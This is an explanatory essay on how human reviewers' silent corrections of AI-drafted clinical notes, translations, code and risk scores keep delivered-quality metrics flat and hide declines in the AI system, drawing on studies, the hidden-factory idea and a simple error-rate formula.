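# Human correction of AI output and the errors it hides from quality metrics

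## Draft output, human correction and the quality that gets measured

Many AI systems now produce work that a person checks before anyone relies on it. Doctors review clinical notes written by software, content moderators review posts flagged by a classifier, programmers review generated code, and editors review generated copy. They usually fix errors as they find them. Organizations often measure quality only after these corrections, using the note the doctor signed or the code the team released. This measurement reflects the work of both the system and its correctors, so it can stay the same when the system gets worse if the people correcting it work harder.

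### One dose, from draft to audit

An ambient AI scribe is a program that drafts a clinic note from a recording of the medical visit. Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?*, compared drafts from two such scribes with the notes that clinicians at the University of California, Irvine filed. In one draft, the dose of the epilepsy drug Keppra was "Keppra one pump BID" (BID means twice a day), and the clinician changed it to "Keppra 500 mg BID".

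The same research group interviewed 30 clinicians for *Clinicians' rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026). Several linked transcription mistakes to accents and unclear audio. Most ambient scribes also lack direct access to the patient's chart, so they cannot check a misheard dose against a prescription already on record.

The doctor reads the draft, replaces two words and signs it, and the note becomes part of the medical record. *AI Scribe Safety* (Sorin and Klang, 2026), a letter to a medical informatics journal, says that other clinicians, referrals, orders, billing codes, registries, quality measures and further AI tools may then draw on a signed note. If the hospital's quality team checks every dose in a hundred signed notes against the pharmacy's records a month later, it will find 500 mg twice a day in both places for this note and mark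 it correct.

The team is right about the note, but it can't conclude anything about the scribe, because the result would have been the same if the scribe had got the dose right in the first place.

### Draft and delivered output

*Draft output* is what an AI system produces before any person changes it. *Delivered output* is what someone signs, publishes, merges into a shared codebase or acts on after any human correction. The hospital in the example audited delivered output and learned little about draft output.

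A *silent correction* is a fix that leaves no record of the AI system's error. Irvine kept both versions of its notes, so the researchers could compare them, but a difference between two texts is not itself a record that the first contained an error. *Hidden compensation* is human correction that keeps a quality metric steady and so conceals a fault or a decline in the AI system. A silent correction is a single act by one person, while hidden compensation is an effect on a measurement, usually from many such acts. If the hospital also graded a sample of uncorrected drafts, its doctors could go on correcting silently, and their corrections would conceal much less.

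Neither term implies that the corrector has done anything wrong. A commentary in Medical Economics (2026) gives the example of a physician who catches a subtly wrong dose of the diabetes drug metformin. It describes the catch as "medicine, performed on a draft instead of a blank page".

Three invented examples show the same sequence outside medicine. On a social media platform, a classifier marks a war photograph as forbidden gore and queues it for removal. The draft output here is a proposed action rather than a text. A moderator recognizes the photograph as news reporting and leaves it up. The platform tracks how many users successfully appeal against removals, but nobody appeals this decision because the photograph was never removed.

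A coding assistant at a software company writes a refund function that mishandles the last day of the month. The programmer notices and rewrites one comparison before merging the code, so the company's count of customer-reported defects does not change. In a newsroom, an AI tool drafts a story that gives a company's annual profit as its quarterly profit. The editor fixes the figure before publication, so the paper's count of published corrections does not change either.

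Measuring the quality of corrected output makes sense for the people who rely on it, because they need the published figure to be right, whatever the tool first proposed. The same measurement becomes a problem when a manager uses it to judge the tool, whether to renew a contract, choose between two vendors, or decide that the team needs fewer reviewers. For AI scribes, Coiera and Fraile-Navarro (2026) argue that it is impossible to compare systems or track changes over time without standardized measurement. But even a standardized audit of signed notes would mix each scribe's performance with the diligence of the doctors who used it.

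### Editing for taste, recorded review and automation bias

Many edits don't correct errors. Clinicians at Irvine changed "right arm" to "R arm", "she's doing okay" to "patient reports stable condition", and "Lexapro" to "escitalopram", the drug's generic name. One workable way to separate corrections from other edits is to ask whether the unedited draft contained an error that would matter to someone relying on it, such as a wrong dose.

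The test is harder to apply to intermediate cases. Clinicians also softened "due to" into "likely due to". One doctor complained to Guo and colleagues about saying "possibly" during the visit and finding the diagnosis written up as definite, which is plainly a fault in the draft. Another had learned to write "low suspicion for lupus" instead of "it's not lupus" as legal protection in case the disease turned up later. The same small change can therefore be either a correction or a precaution. Guo and colleagues compared drafts with final notes without the audio or the clinicians' reasons, and they accept that they could not determine why anyone made a particular edit. They also did not verify which version was clinically correct. Any count of corrections based on text alone will have the same problem.

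A planned review can keep a record of errors that correction removes from the note. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) describes a pilot in which 31 physicians used an AI scribe for 7,545 notes and evaluated 356 of them on a survey form. The form covered accidental inclusions, accidental omissions, hallucinations (content the software had made up) and bias. For each error, the physician also rated from 0 to 5 how much harm it could do if nobody corrected it. If the physician then fixes the note, the signed version will look as clean as any other, but the hospital can still count the errors recorded on the form.

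In everyday review, a similar person reads the output in much the same way. AHRQ, the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, describes the clinician as the "final filter" who accepts, rejects or revises what an AI system proposes. A clinician can do this very well without leaving any record that could be counted.

Human correction sometimes fails because of *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a system's output despite available evidence that it is wrong. *Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, distinguishes two kinds of error that this bias can produce. A person makes an omission error by missing a problem because the automated aid did not detect it, and a commission error by following the aid's instruction without checking it or despite contrary information.

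In her laboratory task, students monitored a simulated flight using gauges, which they knew were always accurate, and an automated aid, which they knew was fallible. On a few occasions the aid failed while the correct answer was on the screen. If it gave no prompt when a gauge moved into its red zone, a student who did nothing made an omission error. If it recommended an action that the instruments contradicted, a student who followed the recommendation made a commission error.

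Researchers often discuss automation bias together with *automation complacency*, which AHRQ defines as a tendency to monitor automated systems poorly, especially when they are highly reliable. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, note that researchers had typically treated the two separately and propose a single model based on attention. The overlap matters little when interpreting a quality metric, because in either case the reviewer lets an error through.

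That is what separates both of them from hidden compensation. An error that the doctor misses ends up in the delivered output, where a good enough audit can find it, but an error that the doctor fixes never gets there. The same doctor can easily do both in one morning, because some errors are easier to notice than others. "One pump" of an epilepsy drug looks odd to anyone who knows the drug. *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations* reports a test in which a scribe recorded a strength of 145 mg as 160 mg, and nothing about the figure 160 looks wrong. Omissions are even harder to notice, as Sorin and Klang point out, because a note does not show what it leaves out. The number of errors that remain after review therefore depends on both how many the drafts contained and what share people caught, and a change in one can offset a change in the other.

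### The hidden factory

Manufacturing engineers met a version of this problem long before AI. In the early 1960s, Armand Feigenbaum, an American quality-control specialist, studied a General Electric facility and found that about 30 percent of the activity there was unplanned, unscheduled and of no use to the customer, according to Walsh's *How to find and fix hidden factories*, an article for MIT's business school. When a process went wrong, workers improvised workarounds, which became routine over time. Feigenbaum called this the *hidden factory*. In IndustryWeek's *Dr. Armand Feigenbaum on the Cost of Quality and the Hidden Factory* (1994), he defined it as "that part of your organization that exists to do bad work", and added that nobody wants to do bad work but the process drives people into it.

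Revelle (2013), in *The Hidden Factory*, defines the term in more detail as the share of total capacity used for reworking unsatisfactory parts, replacing recalled products, retesting and reinspecting rejected units, and storing them in the meantime. He applies it to hospitals and offices as well as plants. He also describes a manager at an aerospace firm in the 1980s who heard an estimate of 15 to 40 percent in a training class and insisted that his engineering division could not exceed about 5 percent. The audit he ordered to prove it found 33 percent.

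The figures deserve some caution. Revelle's comes from a story recalled decades later, and Feigenbaum based his estimate of 20 to 40 percent of capacity at many American companies on his experience as a consultant, without setting out data in the interview. The accounting point does not depend on these figures, though. If a production line gets 80 units in 100 right the first time and its workers repair another 18, a final count shows 98 good units, and a manager who sees only that count cannot know about the 18 repairs. Lazarus, writing in the trade press, adds that when a company has a good reputation for quality, its management has little incentive to ask what the reputation costs.

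Feigenbaum told IndustryWeek that ten or fifteen years of computerization had, if anything, enlarged the hidden factory, because companies had too often "simply automated waste". A recent office case from the business school IMD fits that description. After a company introduced an AI assistant, customer-facing teams reported spending more time validating and explaining. Nobody measured the validation, so it did not appear in the company's account of its efficiency gains.

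The hidden factory is mainly an idea about cost. Feigenbaum wanted managers to find the wasted capacity and use it. The same rework also takes away information about how well the first step of the process is performing, and hidden compensation is about that loss.

### Bainbridge's ironies

The other main source of the idea is *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's paper about operators in process plants and on flight decks. She argued that a designer who thinks of the operator as unreliable tries to automate the operator away, but leaves the operator whatever tasks the designer cannot work out how to automate. The operator ends up with an arbitrary collection of jobs, including watching the automation.

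Bainbridge thought people were badly placed to do that job. Even a highly motivated person cannot keep watching a display on which very little happens for more than about half an hour. Making the operator keep a log does not help, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. The company also installed the computer because it decides better or faster than the operator, so it is unclear what standard the operator should use to judge its decisions. The skills needed to step in also fade without practice. Bainbridge reported concern that the automated plants of her day were "riding on" the skills of former manual operators, which later generations would not have.

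The passage closest to hidden compensation is about compensation by the machine. She wrote that automatic control can "camouflage" a failure by correcting for it, so that no trend becomes apparent until the process is beyond control. For example, a controller might open a valve slightly wider each day to make up for a slow leak. The reading would stay on target until the valve could open no further. She advised that automatic systems should monitor for unusual movements of this kind and "should fail obviously".

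With AI drafts the roles are reversed. The software develops the fault and people compensate for it. If a doctor who used to correct three doses a week now corrects ten, the audit result stays the same. Bainbridge did not make this argument herself, since she wrote about faults that machines hide from operators. But she mentioned a plant where managers had to be present on the night shift because the operators would otherwise switch the process to manual. On a night without managers, the quality of the plant's product would have been evidence of the operators' skill, even if the records implied that the controller was responsible.

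### Four indicators of correction

An organization that doesn't grade drafts directly can still look for evidence that people corrected them. An *override rate* is the share of a system's recommendations or actions that people reject or reverse. The doctor in the Keppra case accepted the draft and then edited it, so a count of rejected drafts would miss the fix. *Edit distance* is the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn the draft into the final text, often divided by the text's length. In the Keppra case, it is two words. *Rework time* is the time people spend checking, fixing or redoing AI output, which for Keppra might be several minutes of reading and a few seconds of typing. *Workaround reports* are staff accounts of how people depart from the intended procedure to get the job done despite a fault. For example, a report might describe a doctor who types every dose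 by hand because they no longer trust the scribe with numbers.

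## How correction keeps measured quality flat while the system gets worse

Correctors sometimes introduce errors into text that was right, which also affects the result of an audit like the hospital's. A short formula combines these new errors with the errors in the drafts and the share of those that people catch.

Let e be the *draft error rate*, the share of draft outputs that contain an error that matters. Let k be the *catch rate*, the share of draft errors that people notice and fix correctly before delivery, so that a share 1 − k gets through. Let n be the share of outputs that were correct as drafts and contain an error only because someone edited them. The *delivered error rate* D, the share of delivered outputs that still contain an error that matters, is then

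D = e(1 − k) + n

For simplicity, the formula counts an output as either right or wrong, however many errors it contains.

Systems with very different error rates in their drafts can produce the same D. Suppose auditors find errors in 1 percent of delivered outputs and the correctors add none of their own. The system may have made errors in 1 percent of its drafts and people fixed none of them, or it may have made errors in half its drafts and people fixed 98 percent of those.

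### The parts of the catch rate

To catch an error, someone has to look at the output, notice the problem and fix it correctly. The catch rate is therefore a product, k = r × d × f, where r is the share of outputs that people review, d is the chance that a reviewer notices an error, and f is the chance that the reviewer then fixes it correctly. If a newsroom's editors read 80 percent of AI-drafted stories, notice 90 percent of the errors in them and correct 95 percent of those properly, k is about 68 percent. However carefully they read, k can't exceed 80 percent until they read more stories. (This assumes that errors are equally common in the stories they skip. Editors who pick out the suspicious ones will do better.)

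*Machine Translation and Post-Editing* (Minder, Mestivier and Kübler, 2026) reports counts that can be used to estimate d and f. Three commercial systems translated abstracts of English research papers on language technology into French. Two groups then edited the translations without knowing which system had produced them. One group was made up of researchers in the field, who were encouraged to edit abstracts of their own papers. The other was made up of translators, linguists, and students and teachers of translation. For 24 abstracts that both groups had edited, annotators marked the errors in the machine translation and what each editor had done about them.

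The researchers' drafts contained 353 errors. They fixed 255, changed 30 without correcting them, and left 68 untouched. Assuming they didn't notice the errors they left untouched, they noticed 81 percent of the errors and fixed 89 percent of those, for a catch rate of 72 percent. The translation group fixed 194 of 358 errors, or 54 percent. Most of the gap comes from noticing. By the same assumption, the translation group noticed only 63 percent of the errors but fixed 85 percent of those. The researchers knew the terminology and had often written the paper themselves.

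Both groups also introduced errors into correct text, the researchers 33 times and the translation group 26 times. A quarter of the errors in the researchers' final versions were new, so n isn't always small enough to ignore.

The chance of noticing an error also depends on how the software presents the draft. In *QE4PE*, Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues (2025) planted 13 critical errors in machine translations, for instance by negating a statement or changing a number, and gave the texts to 24 professional translators. Translators who saw highlights on words that might be wrong edited 16 to 20 percent more of the planted errors than those without highlights. Yet most said the highlights had not helped them find errors they would otherwise have missed. A change in the editing screen can thus change k, and with it the delivered error rate, while the drafts stay the same and editors notice no difference.

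### A thousand items before and after a decline

Suppose a team checks 1,000 AI drafts a month and introduces no errors of its own. In March, 100 of the drafts contain an error. The team fixes 90 and misses 10. The vendor then updates the system, and in April 200 drafts contain an error. The team reads more closely, fixes 190 and again misses 10. The delivered error rate is 1 percent in both months, although twice as many drafts contained errors in April.

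In March the team spends 2 minutes checking each item and 5 minutes on each fix. In April the team reads more closely and spends 2.5 minutes checking each item.

| | March | April, with closer checking | April, with the March catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft errors | 100 | 200 | 200 |
| Errors fixed | 90 | 190 | 180 |
| Catch rate | 90% | 95% | 90% |
| Delivered errors | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Checking time (minutes) | 2,000 | 2,500 | 2,000 |
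| Fixing time (minutes) | 450 | 950 | 900 |
| Total time (minutes) | 2,450 | 3,450 | 2,900 |

The team works 1,000 minutes longer in April than in March, an increase of about 41 percent, but the quality report doesn't change. If the team had kept its March pace and its 90 percent catch rate, delivered errors would have doubled to 20, and it would still have worked 450 minutes longer than in March because it would have had 90 more errors to fix. It spent the other 550 minutes keeping ten more errors from reaching customers, an average of 55 minutes per error.

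To hold D steady when e doubles, a team has to halve the share of errors it misses. Here that share fell from 10 to 5 percent. If e doubled again, it would have to fall to 2.5 percent. Compensating therefore gets harder as the drafts get worse, and the team can keep doing it only while it has enough hours.

If D and n stay the same, every additional error in the drafts requires one additional fix, so the rise from 90 fixes to 190 in the example is unavoidable. The extra half minute of checking, however, is an assumption. A worse system might make cruder errors, which people notice without reading more slowly. Slower reading also may not catch more errors. Sarti and colleagues found no clear relationship between how fast a translator worked and how much the editing improved the text. But they compared different translators, and faster translators may be more skilled, so their result doesn't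 show what happens when the same person slows down.

### Weaker drafts and similar finished texts

The closest real equivalent of the March and April comparison is an experiment in *Neural Machine Translation Quality and Post-Editing Performance* (Zouhar, Tamchyna and colleagues, 2021). It used 13 English-to-Czech translation systems. Ten came from the same training procedure, which the researchers stopped at different points, so some were in effect worse versions of the others. Professional translators edited the systems' drafts, and a separate group of professional reviewers then revised the edited texts.

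The researchers measured how much the editors and reviewers changed the texts, using a similarity score on which 1 means two texts are identical. The edited texts scored 0.65 against the drafts of the weakest system and 0.80 against those of the three systems whose drafts needed the least change. The reviewers' versions scored 0.94 against the edited texts that began with the weakest system, and between 0.93 and 0.95 against those that began with the other three. Someone who saw only the reviewers' changes would have had little reason to suspect that the weakest system was so much worse.

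The pattern was not perfect, since across all the systems reviewers made slightly fewer changes when the original draft was better. The amount a reviewer changes is also only a rough measure of the number of errors left in a text. Editing times in the experiment were less neat than those in the worked example. Translators changed weaker drafts more, but the time they needed didn't rise predictably, partly because some seem to have taken breaks in the middle of a document while the clock ran.

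Final quality also depends on who corrects the drafts. In the French study, DeepL produced the best drafts and eTranslation, the European Commission's translation service, produced the worst. The group of researchers edited eTranslation's drafts more heavily, with an average editing score of 24.4 compared with 13.8 for DeepL's, and Minder and colleagues report that the poor drafts did not seem to lower the quality of this group's final versions. The translation group edited less, scoring 10.6 on eTranslation's drafts and 7.1 on DeepL's, and its final versions were worse where the drafts were worse. An agency that employed only the researchers could have switched from DeepL to eTranslation and seen little change in its finished abstracts, while one that employed the translation group would have delivered worse text. The comparison of final quality covers only 24 abstracts, so it is better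 evidence that editors can compensate for poor drafts than of how fully they usually do.

### Clinical notes before and after correction

*For the record* (O'Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues, 2026), a review of voice technology in dentistry and wider healthcare, reports that human review reduced clinically significant errors from 63.6 to 7.8 percent in notes made with speech recognition. These well-known figures come from an older study, *Analysis of Errors in Dictated Clinical Documents Assisted by Speech Recognition Software* (Zhou, Blackley and colleagues, 2018). In that study, they are the percentages of notes with at least one such error, and doctors did only a small part of the correcting.

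Zhou and colleagues examined 217 notes that 144 doctors had dictated in 2016 at two American healthcare organizations. Software transcribed each recording, a professional transcriptionist edited the text, and the doctor reviewed and signed it. The researchers made their own transcript of every recording, replaying it at different speeds and consulting the patient's record where a word was unclear. They then compared all three versions with their transcript. They called an error clinically significant if it could plausibly change how someone interpreted the note. In one case, the text said a patient "did agree" with a recommendation when the doctor had said "disagreed".

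Of the 217 software drafts, 138 (63.6 percent) contained at least one clinically significant error. That number fell to 32 (14.7 percent) after the transcriptionists had finished and to 17 (7.8 percent) after the doctors had signed. If nobody introduced new errors, e is 63.6 percent, D is 7.8 percent and the combined catch rate is about 88 percent. The transcriptionists account for most of the drop in affected notes, 106 out of 121.

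This matters when applying the figures to today's AI scribes, whose drafts usually go straight to the clinician. Doctors in the 2018 study cleared the errors from about half of the affected notes that reached them. That probably understates how well doctors could correct raw drafts, since the transcriptionists had already removed the easier errors. But 88 percent is not an estimate of what a doctor working alone will catch. The errors have also changed. In the studies that O'Kane and colleagues reviewed, most errors in generated notes were omissions, which are harder to notice than a garbled drug name.

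In the dictation study, when transcriptionists couldn't make out a word, they left a visible blank for the doctor to fill in. Sixteen signed notes still had such blanks, and in three of them the missing word was clinically significant. The transcriptionist had already marked the problem, so the doctor only had to read the note and supply a word. Zhou and colleagues take this as evidence that some clinicians may not review their notes thoroughly, if at all. The weak point in the catch rate was therefore probably r rather than d.

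The two organizations used the same speech-recognition product. Drafts at the first had 7.6 errors per 100 words, counting errors of every kind, and drafts at the second had 6.6, a difference that could be due to chance. Signed notes at the first had 0.2 errors per 100 words and those at the second had 0.6, a difference too large to attribute to chance. An auditor who saw only the signed notes could have wrongly concluded that the first organization had bought much better software. The mix of documents may explain some of the gap in signed notes, since only one organization contributed office notes, and signed office notes had fewer errors than the other types.

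All these counts are probably a little low. In a check on 33 notes, each of the two annotators missed about a fifth of the errors the other found, though most of these missed errors were minor.

A more recent study of AI-written notes found less favorable results from editing. Song, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, tested a language model that drafts discharge notes at a hospital in Seoul. Six emergency doctors each edited its drafts for 50 past cases in a simulated records system. Three other doctors then rated the drafts and the edited notes from 1 to 5 without knowing which was which. After editing, the average rating for conciseness rose from 3.98 to 4.23, but correctness fell from 4.45 to 4.38 and completeness from 4.34 to 4.23.

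These results are not enough to conclude that the doctors made the notes worse. The differences are small, the raters agreed only loosely about correctness, and they saw the same 50 drafts six times each. When the researchers counted only the first rating of each case, drafts and edited notes no longer differed significantly on correctness or completeness. The result still fits the formula. An audit of the 50 drafts found six omissions and one invented detail, a splint and dressing that nobody had applied. When e is this low, correction can remove little, and the errors or omissions that editors introduce can offset much of the gain.

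Five of the six doctors deleted the invented splint, and the least experienced one left it in. The drafts were identical, so comparing the finished notes on this point would have ranked the doctors by their editing rather than measured the quality of the drafts.

Researchers still have little comparable data on ambient scribes in ordinary use. Guo and colleagues examined edits to drafts from 200 visits in Irvine. Clinicians most often changed clinical facts, such as orders for tests and procedures (40.0 percent) and symptoms (30.3 percent), compared with 7.2 percent for language style. The study did not check which version was accurate, so these figures can't be used to calculate the drafts' error rate or the share of errors that clinicians caught.

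### Metrics that cannot register the fault

Some quality metrics would stay flat even if nobody corrected the output and every error got through.

Automatic translation scores come close to this. In the French study, the score from COMET, a widely used program for rating translations, rose by less than one point out of 100 after people edited the drafts. On the smaller set of texts that human annotators marked, the quality score rose by about 26 points for the researchers and 16 for the translation group. Sarti and colleagues found that a related program showed no improvement in edited biomedical texts that human judges thought much better. A company that tracked only such a score would see almost the same figure for raw and edited text, so a flat score would be poor evidence either that the drafts were good or that people were fixing them.

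Limited capacity can have the same effect. At the child abuse and neglect hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, call workers decide whether to *screen in* each report, or send it for investigation. In August 2016 the county gave them the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, a program that uses public records to predict whether authorities will later remove a child from home or receive another report about the child. It displays a risk score from 1 to 20. If the predicted risk of removal was 18 or higher, the tool labelled the case a "mandatory screen-in", and a worker needed a supervisor's approval to screen it out.

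The county later discovered that live database queries had wrongly returned zeros, and that the tool had used those zeros to calculate some of the scores. This gave De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) a rare opportunity, because nobody could ethically show wrong scores to child-protection workers as an experiment. For *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, they recalculated the scores with corrected inputs and compared them with the scores the workers had seen. They excluded calls without a displayed score and calls in which the worker had no decision to make because the law required an investigation or one was already open. That left 27,575 records of individual children from 11,802 referrals, covering January 2015 to December 2017.

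Workers screened in about 45 percent of cases both before and after the county introduced the tool, even though some of its scores were faulty. De-Arteaga and colleagues think this is probably because the agency investigates as many cases as its resources allow. If investigators can handle 45 of every 100 reports, workers will send them roughly 45 whether the scores are right, wrong or random. The steady rate is therefore no evidence that workers were correcting the tool. Evidence of that could come only from which cases they chose to screen in.

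Workers' choices of which cases to screen in followed the correct score more closely than the one on the screen. They screened in 66 percent of all cases that the tool labelled mandatory, but only 57 percent of those it had labelled mandatory by mistake. Because the 66 percent includes the mistaken labels, the gap between rightly and wrongly labelled cases must have been wider than nine points.

The evidence is clearer for scores that were too low. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, workers screened in almost 60 percent of those whose risk the tool had underestimated and around 30 percent of the rest. When a case should have carried the mandatory label, they screened it in at roughly the same rate whatever the tool displayed, even when the displayed score for removal was more than 12 points too low. Later visits to the families suggest these decisions were sound. Among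 screened-in cases in the 11 to 15 band, the agency offered services to more than half of the families whose score had been too low and to 15 percent of the others.

Workers were much less successful with scores that were too high. They screened in noticeably fewer overestimated cases only in the top band. Most of the wrong scores were close to the right ones, so we can't tell from the study how workers would cope with a tool that was badly wrong most of the time. The "correct" score is only a prediction from records, so agreement with it doesn't prove that a decision was right for the child.

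De-Arteaga and colleagues could not test why the workers did so well, but they suggest some reasons. The workers still heard the caller's account and could open the county's records, which contained the correct history even when the tool had read it as zero. They had also learned the job before the tool existed. They could do all this without knowing that the tool was faulty. When a worker hears alarming details and sends an investigator despite a score of 12, the decision is ordinary and gives neither her nor her supervisor any reason to suspect an error in a database query.

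One measure improved after the county introduced the tool. The share of investigations that led the agency to offer services rose from 18 to 21 percent, and the share that ended without services or a link to an existing case fell from 63 to 56 percent. The tool may well deserve some of the credit, since most of its scores were right or nearly right. But the figures also reflect the wrong scores and the workers who decided against them. The totals alone do not separate these contributions, so a manager could easily have credited the tool with all of the improvement.

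### The safeguard working as designed

Someone who runs a hotline like Allegheny's might object that nothing has gone wrong. The county kept people in charge of the decision because any predictive tool will sometimes be wrong, and when this one was wrong, the people often coped. De-Arteaga and colleagues draw the same lesson. They warn against full automation and recommend that designers help people identify and correct a tool's mistakes. Zhou and colleagues similarly conclude that the low error rate in signed notes shows how important manual editing is. On this view, the safeguard is succeeding if the delivered error rate stays flat while the drafts get worse.

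This is right about the delivered work, and an organization that abandoned review to make its tool's errors visible would be doing harm. But the delivered error rate reflects people's corrections as well as the tool's accuracy. In the thousand-item example, a manager who reads 1 percent as the tool's error rate believes that it gets 99 of every 100 drafts right, when it actually gets 90 right in March and 80 in April.

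Suppose the manager acts on this mistake, decides that such an accurate tool needs only half as much review, and has the team check every second item as carefully as before. The delivered error rate would rise from 1 to 5.5 percent if the drafts were as accurate as in March, and to 10.5 percent if they were as accurate as in April. The quality reports for the two months are identical, so she can't tell from them which increase to expect.

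When workers correct errors without anyone noticing, the underlying fault stays in place. In Allegheny, workers made up for many of the scores that were too low but did much less about those that were too high, so some families may have been investigated because of a wrong score. Fixing the queries would have helped those families too. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that workers might have detected the glitch if the tool had shown the values behind each score, but add that workers might instead have trusted those values and stopped checking the original records.

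The objection carries more weight where an organization has planned and paid for the correction. In the dictation study, transcriptionists corrected the text as a separate stage, under their own contract. A hospital that uses such a service has the text from before and after their work, and a bill, so it has some chance of noticing that the software is getting worse. A doctor who fixes an AI draft between patients does the same kind of work without a contract or a bill, so the hospital will learn of it only if someone has arranged to record it.

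## Why corrections go unrecorded

When the doctor in Irvine changed "one pump" of Keppra to "500 mg", the correction was evidence that the scribe had got a dose wrong, which the hospital and the vendor could both have used. To preserve that evidence, someone has to keep the draft, the final version and the reason for the change. In everyday work at least one of these is usually lost, often within seconds of the fix.

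### From the fix to the signature

Products and hospitals differ in what they do with a draft's original wording. UCSF Health tells patients that its scribe's recording is a temporary aid and not part of the official medical record. Hospitals have good reason to discard such recordings, which contain private conversations, but afterward nobody can check a disputed word against what the doctor said. Commure, a scribe vendor, keeps audio, transcripts and generated clinical outputs for six years under its *data retention policy*. Even if a user deletes a session, authorized staff can still access the material for legal and audit purposes. When drafts are kept, someone still has to compare them with the signed notes to find the corrections.

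Even then, as in the Irvine comparison, the reason is missing. Of the 30 clinicians whom Guo and colleagues interviewed about their edits, 17 talked about protecting the accuracy of the record, 25 about coding, legal or evidentiary requirements, and 26 about making notes more professional or quicker to read. (These are counts of people who raised a theme, not of edits.)

AI scribes sometimes attributed a spouse's organ transplant to the patient. Deleting that line corrects a serious error, but the deletion would look like the cuts several clinicians made because drafts were too wordy. Additions can be ambiguous too. A neurosurgeon made sure that notes recorded how many weeks of physical therapy a patient had tried, because insurers ask for this before they approve an operation. If that detail appears only in the final version, the scribe may have missed it when the patient said it, or the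 doctor may have added it although nobody had mentioned it aloud.

The doctor could explain the change, but has little reason to. UTHealth Houston's *Introducing – The AI Scribe*, a compliance guide for medical staff, requires providers to review everything, correct errors, ensure medical necessity and bill only for what they did. A doctor who fixes the dose without reporting the scribe's mistake has met all of these duties. The guide also warns about metadata that shows rapid sign-off, but an auditor could use it only to judge the doctor's diligence, not the scribe's accuracy.

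A doctor can fix a wrong dose in an AI-drafted note in seconds, and the fix helps the doctor's own patient. Reporting the error might take several minutes and would mostly help other doctors and their patients, provided that someone reads the report and acts on it.

### Fixing the problem and removing its cause

Nurses faced much the same choice long before AI scribes. In *Why Hospitals Don't Learn from Failures*, Tucker and Edmondson (2003) describe 239 hours of observing 26 nurses at nine American hospitals, followed by interviews with 12 nurses. They chose eight of the hospitals for their reputation for excellent nursing, so poor nursing is unlikely to explain what they found.

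They recorded 194 failures. They called 28 of these errors, in which someone did a task wrongly or unnecessarily when the information needed to avoid it already existed. The other 166 were problems, in which something a nurse needed was missing or something was in the way. Typical problems were regular meals that arrived for diabetic patients and missing medications.

Tucker and Edmondson distinguish two responses to a problem. In *first-order problem solving*, the worker gets whatever is needed to finish the task and carries on. In *second-order problem solving*, the worker also does something about the cause. One night nurse who ran out of clean linen took some from another unit, which is a first-order fix. In another case, an intensive-care nurse transferred a sleeping child on a specialized bed that her unit wanted back. The oncology nurse who received the child returned the bed. She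 also phoned the intensive-care unit's manager, began with "I don't want to get anyone in trouble", and explained what had happened so that it wouldn't happen again.

The researchers counted any attempt to draw attention to a problem as second-order, whether or not anything changed, but only 7 percent of the nurses' responses qualified. For the rest of the problems, the nurses did what they needed to keep caring for the patient and told nobody who could have removed the cause. PSQH's *Turn Short-Term Fixes Into Long-Term Remedies*, an article on related research by Tucker, reports only one instance in which the system changed to prevent a recurrence.

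The nurses worked hard. Nine out of ten whom the researchers followed for a full shift stayed late without pay, by an average of 45 minutes. Tucker and Edmondson blame three things that hospitals usually regard as strengths. Nurses learn to take personal responsibility for solving problems as they arise. Hospitals staff their units efficiently, which leaves no spare time to look into causes. And "empowered" units run without a manager nearby who could take a problem to another department. Seventy percent of the nurses interviewed thought their manager expected them to handle daily disruptions on their own, and speaking up could look like incompetence. Many also found it satisfying to overcome an obstacle for a patient.

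Each fix removes the immediate obstacle, so the unit appears to be coping. Tucker and Edmondson call this an illusory equilibrium. The nurses lost an average of 33 minutes of every eight-hour shift to failures that the hospital could have prevented. Working around these failures left them less time and energy to deal with the causes, and burnout came later. Tucker and Edmondson warn managers that if they hear about no failures, they are probably not present or receptive enough. Tucker told the Harvard Gazette (2002) that hospitals had "no organizational mechanism to learn from these individual failures".

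The 93 percent figure can't be assumed to apply to AI corrections, because none of the nurses was correcting software and a nurse can't overlook missing linen the way a doctor can overlook a wrong dose. In one respect, AI errors are easier to fix silently. A nurse who takes linen from another unit leaves that unit short, and someone there may ask questions, whereas retyping a dose inconveniences nobody else. But software can record an edit automatically, which might make up for people's reluctance to report. A Danish hospital had a system that was supposed to record edits this way.

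### A hospital that collected its corrections

The hospital had used speech recognition for more than a decade to transcribe doctors' notes as they dictated. When the software got a word wrong, the doctor corrected it and labeled the error. Medical secretaries checked these labels and forwarded them to an outside supplier, which used them to update the software's language model. In principle, this process kept corrections from going unrecorded.

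Silja Vase, an information scientist, followed doctors, secretaries and IT staff for her PhD. The University of Copenhagen's *AI was supposed to ease doctors’ workload* (2026) reports that she spent two years on this research and calculated that corrections interrupted doctors roughly 602 times a month. That figure comes from only three months of fieldwork in 2022. In *The Lack of Explainability in Automatic Speech Recognition* (2025), Vase describes shadowing three doctors over 20 shifts and counting the corrections in 220 notes.

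| Doctor (names as in Vase's paper) | Shifts observed | Words | Corrections | Corrections per shift | Projected to ten shifts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| John | 6 | 5,326 | 286 | 48 | 477 |
| Kasper | 8 | 8,625 | 497 | 62 | 621 |
| Peter | 6 | 5,663 | 425 | 71 | 708 |

The last column averages 602, which is the projected number of corrections one doctor would make in a month of ten shifts, based on three doctors. The number of interruptions could be lower, because two corrections in the same sentence may require only one pause. The count is good evidence that these three doctors corrected the software constantly, but much weaker evidence about Danish doctors in general.

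The doctors could not see whether any of this work improved the software. Secretaries and IT staff could see each doctor's hours of use, number of notes and recognition rate, which started at 100 percent and fell each time the doctor corrected a word. One secretary pointed out to Vase that a rate of 97 percent might just mean that a doctor didn't correct much.

The developer reported a recognition rate of over 95 percent for the department. Vase explains that this figure included people who rarely used the system or corrected very little, so they counted as having perfect or nearly perfect recognition. If each correction in her own counts changed a single word, the software got 94.6 percent of John's words right, 94.2 percent of Kasper's and 92.5 percent of Peter's.

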